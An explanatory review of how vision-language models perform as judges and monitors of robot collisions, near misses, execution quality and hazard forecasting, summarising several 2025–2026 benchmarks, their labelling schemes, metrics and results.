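# How well vision-language models judge physical safety and execution quality in video

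## What the models are asked to judge, and how their verdicts are scored

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. Examples include Gemini, Claude and the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Roboticists have begun to show VLMs video of robots and other machines and ask whether the machine hit something, came close to hurting someone, or did its job badly. They do this mostly to save labour. One robot-learning experiment can produce thousands of recorded attempts at a task, called rollouts, and *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) notes that reviewing every one by hand takes a lot of work. How much the models' verdicts can be trusted depends heavily on the question asked.

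A model might be shown a twenty-second clip of a robot arm putting a wine glass in a dish rack. The arm bumps the rack on the way in. The gripper opens too early, and the glass drops a centimetre and leans against a plate. The arm then picks it up again and sets it down properly, and nothing breaks. Four questions apply to this clip, and a model can answer some correctly and others incorrectly.

Robot datasets differ on what counts as success. Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026) pooled about 2,300 real recordings from 23 sources for the benchmark *RoboGrade* and had to reconcile their labels. One source grouped attempts with the failures if they went wrong and then recovered. Evaluators at another could count a goal as reached even when the robot later undid it. Most people would call the glass clip a success because the glass stands in the rack at the end, but it could be labelled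 a failure in one dataset and a success in another.

Two unsafe events happen, a collision and a drop. Both are minor under the RoboGrade rubric because the glass stays intact and within reach. If the rim had chipped, the harm would be severe.

Nothing in the clip suggests that an accident was close, but the same motion with a person's hand next to the rack would be a near miss, a close approach that ends without contact or injury. RoboGrade has no label for near misses. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) does label them in TouchSafeBench, a benchmark of simulated robots moving around people. It defines a near miss as a clip in which robot and person are less than 1.5 metres apart and no contact follows within the warning window. The correct answer for these clips is "safe", so they expose models that raise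 an alarm whenever a person is nearby. This suits an emergency stop, but a factory that wants a log of its close calls would need a different label.

Execution quality is how well the robot did the work, which covers harm done, retries, smoothness and efficiency. RoboGrade scores part of this from 0 to 5. A completed task starts at 5 and loses half a point for minor harm and another half for one or two retries, so the glass clip scores 4. Only the worst harm counts, so the bump and the drop together take off only half a point. If the glass had chipped, the score would be 2.5. In RoboGrade, 38.9% of the successful attempts involved harm, a retry or both.

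### From video to verdict

Software picks still frames from a video for a VLM to judge, and the sampling rate varies widely. Google documents a default of one frame per second for Gemini and warns that fast action may lose detail. In the RoboGrade tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash ran at that default, Qwen3.8-27B got two frames per second, Cosmos-Reason2-32B got four, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 32 evenly spaced frames per camera regardless of clip length. Our twenty seconds of glass handling become 20, 40, 80 or 32 images, and the centimetre drop may fall between two of them.

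The system then converts each frame into tokens, the numerical units that a language model processes. Gemini uses 258 tokens per frame, or 66 at low resolution, so a detail as small as a chip in a glass may be lost in compression. The system also supplies timestamps with the frames so that the model can tell when an event happens. Some recent Gemini models also offer an "agentic" mode, in which the model chooses which parts of the video to load and at what frame rate. Google still recommends fixed sampling when a task needs frame-level precision across a whole clip.

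The other half of the input is text, made up of the robot's instruction and a written rubric. Navasardyan and colleagues published the whole RoboGrade prompt. The model has to report whether the robot completed the instruction by the end of the clip, which subtasks it achieved, every harmful event (with its type, severity and starting time), every retry, and, for failures, whether the robot could still finish without help. The model may answer "Can't tell." A collision is defined as any hit on something other than the target, with the instruction to "Record it even when nothing breaks or moves." Without that line, a model could reasonably leave out the bump against the rack.

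A correct answer for the glass clip might list a minor collision at six seconds, a minor drop at eleven and a retry at thirteen, and mark the task as complete. A predicted event matches a reference event of the same kind if they are within three seconds of each other, or within one frame interval if that is longer.

Other judges return only a number, which is much harder to check. *RoboGaze* (2026) gives the example of a clip in which a hand passes through a cup. The clip comes from a robot world model, a system that generates video of the expected results of a robot's actions. An automatic scorer called VideoScore2 rated the clip 4 out of 5 on physical consistency without identifying a fault. The RoboGaze system named the fault, placed it between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds and graded its severity, so a person can check its verdict by watching those 0.7 seconds.

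### After, during and before the event

A VLM that gives a verdict on a finished recording is a judge. It can use the whole clip and does not have to answer quickly. A monitor assesses the video while the robot is still moving. Monitoring is harder because the model cannot see later frames and must raise the alarm early enough for a person or system to act.

How early is early enough? Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, worked this out from the physics of braking. The warning time a robot needs is

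T_required = T_reaction + T_brake + T_margin,

where the braking time is the robot's speed divided by its deceleration. For illustration, a robot that travels at 1 metre per second and slows by 1 metre per second every second needs one second to stop. Allow half a second to react and half a second of margin, and the alarm must come at least two seconds ahead. Farooq and colleagues also set an earliest acceptable moment, between one and five seconds before that deadline, because a model that warns of everything long in advance would otherwise look prescient. With an allowance of three seconds, an alarm between two and five seconds ahead is actionable. One at six seconds is too early, one at one second is too late, and one that comes only after the unsafe event has begun counts as missed. The team replayed recorded drives to the models, so no robot actually braked on a model's word.

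Wang and colleagues separate the same two jobs in TouchSafeBench. One task is to classify the current state as safe, in collision with the surroundings, or in collision with a person. The other is to warn of a collision before it happens. The human-collision clips in the warning task end between 0.17 and 0.67 seconds before contact, so a model can be right about all of them and still warn too late for a robot that needs two seconds to stop.

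A vision-language model can also judge an action before the robot makes it. A world model generates a video of the planned motion, and the verdict on that video serves as a forecast. *RoboTrustBench* (2026) sets out 13 criteria for such videos, including execution quality and safety risk. It also points out that if the instruction is physically impossible in the scene, a video of the robot completing it smoothly is evidence that the world model made something up. A forecast can be wrong because of the generated video or because of the verdict on it, and a good judge prevents only errors in the verdict.

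### What the verdicts are for

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan and colleagues list the ways laboratories already use these models' verdicts. A verdict can serve as a test result that ranks one policy (the program that controls the robot) above another, a reward from which a policy learns, a filter for selecting training recordings, or a signal that makes a robot stop and try again. They observe that the pipeline treats the verdict as the truth in all of these uses, and that developers rarely examine the model thoroughly first. The consequences of an error depend on the use. If a model that supplies the reward approves clumsy attempts, the policy will learn to be clumsy. If a model that monitors the robot raises false alarms, the robot will stop unnecessarily, and where accidents are rare, most of the alarms may be false.

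The established safety rules for industrial robots have a different basis. ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), set out four methods for robots to work alongside people: monitored stops, hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The latest revision of the main standard, ISO 10218, absorbed that specification, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). Part 2 of the revision (ISO, 2025) has one annex on separation distance and another on limits on contact.

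OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes the two most relevant methods. Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors detect an approaching worker and the robot slows, then stops before it can touch anyone. Under power and force limiting, contact is acceptable because the robot moves too gently to injure. OSHA lists "safety vision systems" alongside light curtains and safety mats, so a camera can be part of the protection. But the camera is used there to detect that someone has entered a space, which is a far narrower task than deciding from video whether a movement was dangerous. The standard also wouldn't help with the wine glass if the arm stood in somebody's kitchen, because ISO (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots to which the public has access.

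### Where the right answers come from

Researchers score a model's verdict by comparing it with a reference label from a simulator, sensors or people.

TouchSafeBench takes its collision labels from contact flags that the simulator sets at every step to record exactly which bodies touch, so the labels don't depend on anyone's opinion. The typical error is a mismatch between label and video, as when a touch is too light to see or happens on a part of the robot that no camera covers. Wang and colleagues found that their human expert, too, did badly on contact with furniture and walls when limited to the cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head. Some apparent model errors on such clips are due to missing visual evidence.

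Sensors can provide safety labels for real-world recordings, but researchers must choose a threshold for "unsafe". Farooq and colleagues based their labels on bumper signals, laser scans and distances to pedestrians in three sets of recordings. The "unsafe" threshold was 0.35 metres in one set, 0.5 in another and 0.6 in the third, so a robot 0.55 metres from a pedestrian is unsafe in the third set and only potentially unsafe in the other two. The team left these numbers out of the prompt to avoid giving away the labelling rule, and wrote "extreme proximity" instead. This is a fair way to test general judgment, but a model that uses a threshold of 0.4 metres will lose marks for interpreting the phrase differently.

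People can label anything a camera shows, including sloppiness, but they miss things. Two annotators who chose the better execution in each of 200 pairs of RoboGrade videos agreed 88% of the time. This figure is not corrected for chance, as some other studies' figures are, using a statistic called kappa. A review of the cases where the annotators' choices differed from the RoboGrade score indicated that they had sometimes overlooked brief retries and harmful events.

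RoboGrade's labels come from a VLM and human reviewers, a combination that is likely to become common. GPT-6.1 Sol drafted the labels, and humans reviewed about half of the episodes, mostly those flagged because the model was unsure or its labels conflicted. Among the flagged episodes, the draft matched the final label on task completion only 73.2% of the time. In an audit of 400 unflagged episodes, reviewers left 90% unchanged. Navasardyan and colleagues excluded OpenAI's models from the comparison so that none would benefit from resembling the labeller. This is a sensible precaution, but the labels could still reflect blind spots that VLMs from different companies share.

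### Why plain accuracy misleads

If 100 rollouts contain 90 successes and 10 failures, a judge that always answers "success" has an accuracy of 90%, even though it catches no failures. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, so this judge scores 50%, the average of 100% on the successes and 0% on the failures. Any judge that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a two-class question and 33% on a three-class question, such as one with the classes no harm, minor harm and severe harm.

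F1 combines two quantities for one class. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, recall is the share of real events that the judge catches, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. The false alarm rate is the share of safe clips that the judge calls unsafe or, in this example, the share of successes that it calls failures. The table also includes a judge that catches 6 of the 10 failures and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 successes.

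| Judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "success" | 90% | 50% | 47% | 0% |
| Always "failure" | 10% | 50% | 9% | 100% |
| Catches 6 of 10 failures, flags 9 of 90 successes | 87% | 75% | 70% | 10% |

Accuracy needs careful interpretation, because the only useful judge ranks second on it. False alarm rates do too, because they depend on which safe clips are counted. Wang and colleagues count only near misses. In the early-warning task, however, the models raised false alarms more often on the safe clips that were meant to be easy. On average, they judged 39% of those clips correctly, compared with 44% of the near misses.

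RoboFAC-7B, a model trained specifically to detect robot failures, had a reported accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the clips were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost as well. *FailBench* (Navasardyan et al.) tested the model on 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source. The model identified all 30 failures but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures, for a balanced accuracy of 53%.

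Farooq and colleagues' monitoring results should also be compared with those of a program that always answers "safe". Their most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL, is a small open model that newer ones have long since overtaken. It reached about 73% accuracy from camera frames alone, while the always-safe program would have reached 71.6%, the share of frames that were safe. With the longest run of frames, Qwen2.5-VL recognised none of the unsafe ones, which made up 4% of the data. Its macro-F1 of 41% is still clearly above the program's 28%, because it identified about three in ten of the "potentially unsafe" frames. Detecting those is more useful for a monitor than detecting unsafe ones, because it leaves time to brake.

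## Collisions and near misses checked against recorded contacts

TouchSafeBench, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, is the most direct test of whether a VLM can tell that a robot has hit something. They built it in Habitat 3.0, a simulator of furnished homes with animated people. The robot is a Spot, a four-legged machine about a metre long with an arm at the front. In half of the episodes the robot follows a person around the home, and in the other half the robot and the person move household objects in the same rooms. The 49 homes, ten random starts per home for each activity, and three human figures give 2,940 episodes.

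In 73% of the episodes, the robot touches the person, which ends the simulation. Half of the episodes include a collision with walls or furniture. These collisions all happen while the robot is following someone, because its navigation program avoids obstacles in the object-moving episodes.

Wang and colleagues cut 450 clips for each of the current-state and early-warning tasks, with 150 clips for each of the three possible answers. Each clip shows three separate moments from one or more cameras rather than continuous video. When the robot hits furniture, all three moments occur during the contact. When it hits a person, the moments are the last three steps of the simulation, which span less than a tenth of a second, and only the final step shows the contact.

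The prompt gives the robot's size and the position of its arm camera. The model has to estimate the distance to the person at each moment, report whether that distance is shrinking and flag any contact. It then answers "safe", "collision with the surroundings" or "collision with the person".

The team tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model with extra training in spatial and physical reasoning for robots. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger general models. In the table, "arm and head" means one camera on the robot's arm and one on the person's head. "All four" adds two overhead cameras that follow the robot and the person, and "map" is an overhead drawing of both paths.

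| Judge | View | Current state, macro-F1 | Early warning, macro-F1 | False alarms on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Arm and head | 51% | 41% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | All four | 56% | 48% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | Map | 37% | 51% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Arm and head | 47% | 48% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All four | 51% | 49% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Map | 39% | 50% | 28% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Arm and head | 50% | 42% | 34% |
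| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | All four | 46% | 41% | 34% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Map | 24% | 40% | 6% |
| Human expert | Arm and head | 58% | 60% | 47% |
| Human expert | All four | 74% | 75% | 22% |

Random guessing would score about 33% on macro-F1. GPT-5.5 scored highest on the current state, at 56% with all four cameras. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on early warning, at 51.2% with coloured depth images, slightly above any early-warning score in the table. Each model score is uncertain by about five points either way, so many gaps between models are too small to rank them.

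### Contact with furniture is the weak point

On average across models and input types, the judges recognised 39% of collisions with a person and only 21% of collisions with the surroundings. They correctly judged 76% of ordinary safe clips and 79% of near misses, so they tended strongly to answer "safe" when judging the current state.

The 21% is an average of results that range from 2% to 43%, depending on the model and the input. The labels also lower the models' scores slightly. In 22 of the 150 furniture clips, the robot also touches the person, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always answered "person" for these, which counts as an error. Even if the models got all 22 wrong, excluding those clips would raise the average only to about 25%.

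To test whether a person could see these contacts, Wang and colleagues gave the same clips and prompts to one human expert who didn't know the labels. With only the arm and head cameras, the expert was no better than the models on the furniture class, scoring an F1 of 34% against 35% for GPT-5.5 and 42% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

With all four cameras, the expert's F1 on furniture rose to 60%, while GPT-5.5 reached 43% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46%. The overhead views evidently contain information that the models do not use. The size of the human advantage is less certain, because only one person was tested, and that person completed the two camera conditions in a fixed order and may have improved with practice.

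The models' written explanations suggest how the errors arise. In most missed furniture collisions, a wall or door frame fills the arm camera's view, and the model rules out a collision because the robot's body is behind the camera, although the prompt states that the arm and gripper are part of the body. In other cases, the model describes a wall as extremely close but doesn't call it contact unless the frames show one object sinking into the other, bending it or pushing it away. A robot leaning on a solid wall does none of those things, so footage of that contact cannot meet the model's criterion.

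In some explanations, models treat the three moments as unrelated photographs and report a steady distance while the gap closes. In other responses, they default to "safe" unless contact is undeniable.

Errors in the opposite direction mostly involve the person. A model may report a collision because a person looks close, even if that person is standing still outside the robot's path. When the person is out of view, it may infer a collision from a blocked head camera. A wrong distance estimate can also lead the model to warn about a person when the robot is heading for a table. In clips where the robot was about to hit furniture, about half of the errors were warnings about the person.

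The models did recognise furniture contact when the evidence was extreme, such as when a flat surface completely blocked the arm camera. All of this comes from text that a model wrote alongside its answer, and that text may not describe what produced the answer.

### Near misses, maps and robotics training

The models seldom report a contact in progress, but when asked to warn of collisions in advance, they often predict one that never happens. They called fewer than half of the safe clips safe. They caught 57% of imminent collisions with a person and 34% of those with furniture.

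With the arm and head cameras, GPT-5.5 raised an alarm on 77% of near misses and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 64%. Extra cameras made no clear difference to any model's rate, but the expert's fell from 47% to 22%. These rates are rough because there are only 50 near-miss clips, and Wang and colleagues disregard gaps of less than about 20 points. The expert's 22% is 4 alarms on 18 clips. GPT-5.5's exact figure, 77.3%, may not be strictly comparable with the others, because it does not correspond to a whole number of clips out of 50 but does match 116 of the 150 safe clips of all kinds.

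The map cut false alarms sharply, to 34% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It shows whether two paths converge, which a close-up of a person does not. It also raised GPT-5.5's early-warning score from 41% to 51%. But it made every model worse at judging the current state, because it marks only the centres of the robot and the person. To detect a touch from those two points, a model has to account for the size of each body and the direction the robot is facing.

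In a real building, the robot would have to build the map itself and track the people on it. It could then compute its distance to a person without a VLM. Wang and colleagues leave such a geometric baseline to future work.

Gemini Robotics-ER raised far fewer false alarms than the general models. Its false-alarm rate was 34% with the arm and head cameras and as low as 14% with coloured depth images. But it also missed more real collisions, so its macro-F1 was no higher. Its F1 on imminent collisions with a person was 42%, compared with 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the map, it raised false alarms on only 6% of near misses, but its F1 on imminent furniture collisions was under 9%.

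One would expect this pattern if robotics training had made the model less likely to raise an alarm but no better at telling danger from safety. The two Gemini models may differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that the training caused the pattern. Whatever the cause, a buyer who looked only at false alarms would pick the model that misses more collisions.

### Why depth images did not help

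Wang and colleagues tested nine kinds of input, including colour images, depth from the simulator, depth predicted from the colour images, and combinations. A depth image records how far each visible surface is from the camera. Replacing colour with depth usually lowered scores. GPT-5.5's F1 on furniture contact fell from 35% with colour images to 14% with depth and 7.5% with coloured depth. With both colour and depth, its F1 was 37%, which is within the margin of error of the result for colour alone.

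The camera's distance to a surface differs from the robot's. To infer contact from the camera's distance, a model needs to know where the camera sits on the robot, how far the body extends around it and how small a gap counts as contact. The prompt describes the camera and the body in words, but nothing in the images ties them to the depth values. The dataset also stores depth in only 256 levels over ten metres, so each level covers about four centimetres, and a robot touching a table can look the same as one three centimetres away.

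Coloured depth did somewhat better on early warning, where the trend in distance matters more than the exact gap. It raised GPT-5.5 from 41% to 46% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 48% to 51%, gains about as large as the uncertainty. The benefit disappeared when the team added overhead depth views, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's false alarms on near misses rose from 62% to 88%. Overhead depth measures distance from the overhead camera, so it is less informative about the robot's approach than depth measured from the robot.

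### Bad prompts, bad graphics or bad distance estimates

To test whether the prompt caused the low scores, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 120 clips per task under four versions of the prompt, including one with new wording and another with the answer letters swapped. No version beat the original by more than 3.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for only a letter, without the distance estimates, lowered the score on the current state by 5.8 points. When the team repeated the same prompt, GPT-5.5 changed its answer on about one clip in ten, so its individual answers are less stable than its average scores.

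The simulated images could also have caused the poor results. To check this, the team tested GPT-5.5 on THÖR-MAGNI, which contains real indoor recordings of a wheeled robot driving among walking people. Each clip was filmed from a camera on one person's head, and motion capture gives the true distance to the robot. Nobody touched the robot in these recordings. The model had to detect whether the robot was within one metre or, for early warning, predict whether it was about to come that close.

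GPT-5.5 was right on 52% of the 50 current-state clips, no better than a coin toss. It flagged 10 of the 12 near misses, in which the robot came within 1.5 metres but never within 1 metre. On early warning, it was right 66% of the time and flagged 4 of 12 near misses.

GPT-5.5's intermediate answers show that its errors came mainly from its estimates. On 49 of the 50 clips in each task, its verdict followed correctly from those estimates. When judging the current state, for example, it reported danger if one of its estimated distances was below a metre. But these distances had a correlation of only 0.24 with the measured ones. In six of 20 frames where the robot was more than two metres away, GPT-5.5 put it within one metre.

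Early warning probably went better because its frames were half a second apart rather than a tenth, so the robot looked visibly larger from frame to frame as it approached. The wider spacing didn't help when the robot stayed far away and was often out of the picture, and GPT-5.5 still predicted a near-collision in 8 of 13 such clips.

These results make it unlikely that artificial graphics explain the errors about people. They cannot confirm the finding about furniture, because the recordings contain no contact and no furniture class. The test also covered only one model, used a camera on a person instead of the robot, and included so few clips that the accuracies are uncertain by about 14 points. GPT-5.5 did not report physical contact in any of the 100 clips, so its false alarms came from misjudged distance and motion.

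### What counts as a contact

TouchSafeBench's contact flags do not distinguish a light brush from a crash. How much harm a contact does depends partly on its force, which is hard to recover from pictures. Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026), in *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, tested whether models can recover it, using recordings from real force sensors. In one dataset, a person opened drawers and doors with an instrumented gripper, and in the other, people remotely controlled robots through more than 140 tasks. For each of 13 models, mostly video and robot-control models, the researchers trained a very small readout to predict the force from the model's internal representation of the images, rather than questioning the model in words.

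Most of the representations contained enough information to tell when the gripper was pressing on something, but not how hard. The best model, a video encoder called V-JEPA, accounted for at most 17% of the variation in force during contact. For Cosmos-Reason2, a VLM built for robotics, force predictions from its representations were less accurate on the drawers and doors than always guessing the average force.

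A model may therefore encode some evidence of contact even when its answer is wrong, although contact is much easier to detect in a close view of a gripper on a drawer than when a robot's side touches a sofa. A judge's report that a touch occurred is also more trustworthy than its estimate of how hard the touch was.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) use a broader definition of contact in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*. They showed eleven VLMs images of a simulated robot arm, along with a rule to leave certain objects alone. The robot breaks the rule if it disturbs one of those objects in any way, including by pushing something else into it.

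A simulator can record such indirect contacts, but a real robot often can't detect them by touch. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) notes that when two objects collide and neither is the robot or something it is carrying, no sensor on the robot measures the contact. A camera may be the only way to detect these collisions, which makes them a good use for a VLM judge if it can learn to recognize them.

Several benchmarks from 2026 use simulator records to score robots rather than video judges. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) shows that a robot can collide with things while following directions to its goal and still count as successful. *SafeStage* (2026) describes two other benchmarks, SafeManip, which checks for events such as unsafe releases, and OopsieVerse, which tracks damage to objects. Their labels would also suit a test of video judges, but *MANIGUARD* (2026) points out that a "safe" label means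 only that the robot broke none of the written rules.

### Forecasting a hazard from planned commands

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) tests newer models on a related task, using a benchmark of 300 questions. Each question gives a model the current camera images from a simulated robot, the robot's joint positions and about one second of planned commands, written as numbers. The model outputs the probability that carrying out the commands will cause a hazard, and 50% or more counts as an alarm.

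The labels come from running the commands in the simulator and recording the physical events. One kind of hazard is an unintended collision with an impulse of at least one newton-second, for example a push of ten newtons for a tenth of a second. Light grazes don't count, though they do in TouchSafeBench. Other hazards are an object falling off its support and a knife touching a person's hand. Two annotators who watched the recordings agreed with 97.3% of the labels.

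A hundred of the questions are hazardous and 200 are safe. Of the safe ones, 101 have the same images and robot position as a hazardous question and differ only in the commands. A model that judges by how dangerous the scene looks will get one of the two wrong.

The model has to predict the event without seeing footage of it. In the two-armed tasks, it must work out from 224 numbers where both arms will go. A model could fail at this and still recognise the same collision on video. The scores below are for models that were not trained on the task.

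| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hazards caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 73.0% | 71% | 25% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 72.5% | 73% | 28% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.0% | 73% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 69.5% | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 67.5% | 65% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | 49% | 14.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 66.0% | 48% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 63.8% | 35% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.3% | 35% | 8.5% |
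| Cosmos3-Super | 49.5% | 2% | 3% |

The format of the commands makes a large difference. In the single-arm tasks, the commands directly specify how the gripper will move, and GPT-6-Astra caught all 15 collisions that the commands would cause, with no false alarms on the 30 matching safe questions. In the two-armed tasks, the commands are joint positions, which a model must first convert into positions in the room, and GPT-6-Astra caught 10 of 17 such collisions. Much of the shortfall probably comes from errors in geometry rather than in perceiving the scene.

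The knife questions come closer to testing visual perception. A robot cuts a vegetable beside a person, and the hazardous and safe versions differ only in where the person's hands are, not in the planned cut. Eight of the ten models flagged every hazardous cut, but seven of those eight also flagged at least 86% of the safe ones. Those seven reacted to the knife regardless of where the hands were, much as the models in TouchSafeBench reacted to a nearby person. Gemini 4 Argon was the exception, flagging all seven hazardous cuts and two of the 14 safe ones.

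The models also differ in how readily they flag a hazard. Claude Opus 5.5 missed about two thirds of the hazards but seldom flagged a safe motion, while GPT-6-Astra caught twice as many hazards at more than three times the false alarm rate. *Watch, Don't Glance* (Hanif, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split among eleven open models on computer-generated video. Some of its clips contain one event that breaks a rule, such as an illegal chess move, and the models either nearly always answered that nothing was wrong or raised many false alarms.

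More information improved the strongest models' scores, but only by a few points at a time. Shan and colleagues gave them generated images of the expected outcome, then a drawing of the gripper's planned path, then the task description, the exact labelling rules and three solved examples. GPT-6-Astra's score rose from 72.5% to 75.5%, then 78.0%, then 81.0%. A conventional program that checked the planned motion against the simulator's exact object shapes scored 75.3%, ahead of every model in the table. It raised false alarms on only 3.5% of the safe questions, but caught only 54% of the hazards, because geometry alone cannot predict that a cup will slip.

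### Training on recorded hazards

Shan and colleagues also trained their own detector, Safe-Guard, a network with 1.7 million parameters. It takes in the camera images, the robot's position, the planned commands and a generated image of their predicted result. They trained it on data from about 22,000 short simulated motions, some deliberately altered to cause accidents, and took the labels from the recorded events. Safe-Guard scored 94.2% on the 300 questions.

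Safe-Guard was trained on these hazards, while GPT-6-Astra, which scored 72.5%, was not. The team also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an ordinary open VLM, on the same hazards. It scored 91.1% when given the generated images and the drawn path as additional input. On a larger set of 1,352 new motions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 89.4% and Safe-Guard 92.1%. Most of the advantage over the models without this training therefore seems to come from training on recorded hazards, and a VLM can benefit from it almost as much as a purpose-built network.

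The advantage shrinks on four tasks absent from the detectors' training data, where Safe-Guard fell to 75.9% and the fine-tuned VLM to 73.7%. On a sample of 200 motions from those tasks, GPT-6-Astra scored 74.4% with all the extra information, and an earlier version of Safe-Guard scored 77.0%. GPT-6-Astra caught more of the sample's 57 hazards, 43 compared with 36 for the earlier Safe-Guard, but it also flagged 27% of the safe motions, compared with 9%.

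To test whether the detector prevents accidents, the team let it reject a simulated robot's planned motions during tasks. After each rejection, the robot backed off and planned again. Over 400 trials on four tasks, the share with a hazardous event fell from 27.0% to 10.8%, and the robot completed its task slightly more often (81.3% against 78.5%). Frequent retreats alone do not explain the drop in hazardous events. In a smaller run, rejecting the same share of motions at random reduced the share of hazardous trials only from 27.5% to 25.0%, while Safe-Guard reduced it to 10.0%.

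About four in five of Safe-Guard's rejections in the 400 trials were still false alarms, because hazardous motions are rare. That was tolerable here because an unnecessary retreat took only about 1.4 seconds on average in the smaller run. On the four unfamiliar tasks, the share of hazardous trials fell less, from 29.8% to 17.3%. After further training on 196 motions recorded on a real robot arm, Safe-Guard reduced hazards in staged situations on that arm from 43 of 60 runs to 6.

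These trials did not include the general-purpose models, which would have been far too slow. Safe-Guard adds 32 milliseconds to each decision. With all the extra information, GPT-6-Astra and the two other leading models took median times of 21 to 48 seconds to assess about one second of motion.

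## Staged hazard videos: seeing the danger and timing the warning

One hospital report used for the benchmark ASIMOV-2.0 describes a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. A simulator's contact flags can show that a robot touched someone, but they cannot represent a case like this. Footage of such moments is scarce, and nobody can stage a real poisoning. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) argue against waiting for robots to cause accidents, because that would yield little data and do serious harm to people. Instead, they scripted accidents and used a video generator to create the footage.

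The scripts are based on injury reports from NEISS, a US system that gathers about 500,000 reports a year from a sample of roughly 100 hospitals. Gemini 2.5 Pro turns a report into a scenario, and Veo 3, Google's video generator, renders it as a photorealistic clip of five to ten seconds in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. For *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a later version of Veo to generate clips of household robots. They also took accidents from a robot simulator, and caused some of these on purpose by steering the robot by hand.

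Generated video can break the laws of physics, and both teams removed clips that visibly did. This check will detect a cup sinking through a table but is more likely to miss a fall that takes half a second too long. That timing error would change the right answer to any question about the last moment to step in.

A scripted hazard can also be too easy to notice. Pu and colleagues' template for the video generator has slots for a trigger event, a climax and a consequence, in that order. Its sample camera direction is a steady medium shot that follows the subject in "cinematic lighting". A robot's camera seldom gets such a good view, so a model may do worse on real footage than on these clips.

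### Naming the injury and choosing the moment

ASIMOV-2.0-Video has 287 clips, each rated by five people. Jindal and colleagues required at least 60% of the raters to agree and dropped clips where the raters' intervention times had a standard deviation of a second or more. A separate part of the benchmark describes 319 scenarios in words.

Given the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the most likely injury from four options with an average accuracy of 92.3%. On video, accuracy at recognising risks was 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by less, but Google's models generated the test's scenarios and videos, which may have given it an advantage. The written and video scenarios are different sets, so the gap may partly reflect harder cases on video. The written scenarios also make the task easier by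 mentioning details such as the pill, which a model watching a video has to spot.

In the timing task, a model must identify the last moment when someone could still have prevented the injury. In an example in Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the model identifies electric shock as the risk and puts the last chance to intervene at 3.5 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by an average of 0.75 seconds and came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of clips. GPT-5 came that close in only about 8%, according to *VLESA* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

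In a clip of five to ten seconds, about 10% to 20% of random guesses would fall within half a second of the correct time. GPT-5 did worse than that, which suggests a consistent error such as answering too late.

No model could be expected to reach 100%, because the human answer is uncertain. If five raters' times have a standard deviation of one second, the standard error of their average is about 0.45 seconds, almost as large as the half-second tolerance. Raters presumably agree more closely on most clips, but where they agree least, a model could pick the true moment and still be marked wrong.

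Sources also disagree about how many of the clips are dangerous. Jindal and colleagues count 94 with a realistic injury and 193 without one, which they describe as potentially confusing. Hu and colleagues write that the set contains only unsafe videos, and they found a valid intervention time in 189. If both counts are right, at least 95 of those 189 clips have a "last chance to prevent the injury" but no realistic injury. Timing scores on the benchmark are hard to interpret until someone resolves this.

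### Newer scores are hard to compare

Hu and colleagues tested their own monitor, VLESA, on the same clips in June 2026. It uses a general model, Llama 4 Scout, to infer the goal of the person in the video and predict their next action. A much smaller Qwen model, trained for this job, then judges whether that action would be safe given the goal. The monitor raised an alarm at the labelled moment in 43% of clips and within half a second of it in 72%. When a Llama model without this safety training replaced the Qwen model, the figures were 19% and 40%.

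The 72% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 56% measure different things, so the higher figure is not clear evidence of improvement. Gemini had to choose one moment from the whole clip. Hu and colleagues showed their monitor the frames around the right moment and counted how often it raised an alarm, so a monitor that always raises an alarm would score 100%.

VLESA's filter is more selective than that. On a separate test of photographs paired with written actions, it caught 89% of the unsafe actions, compared with 35% for the untrained filter, and wrongly rejected 10% of the safe ones. This is good evidence that training helped the filter judge described actions, but the test didn't measure its false alarm rate on video.

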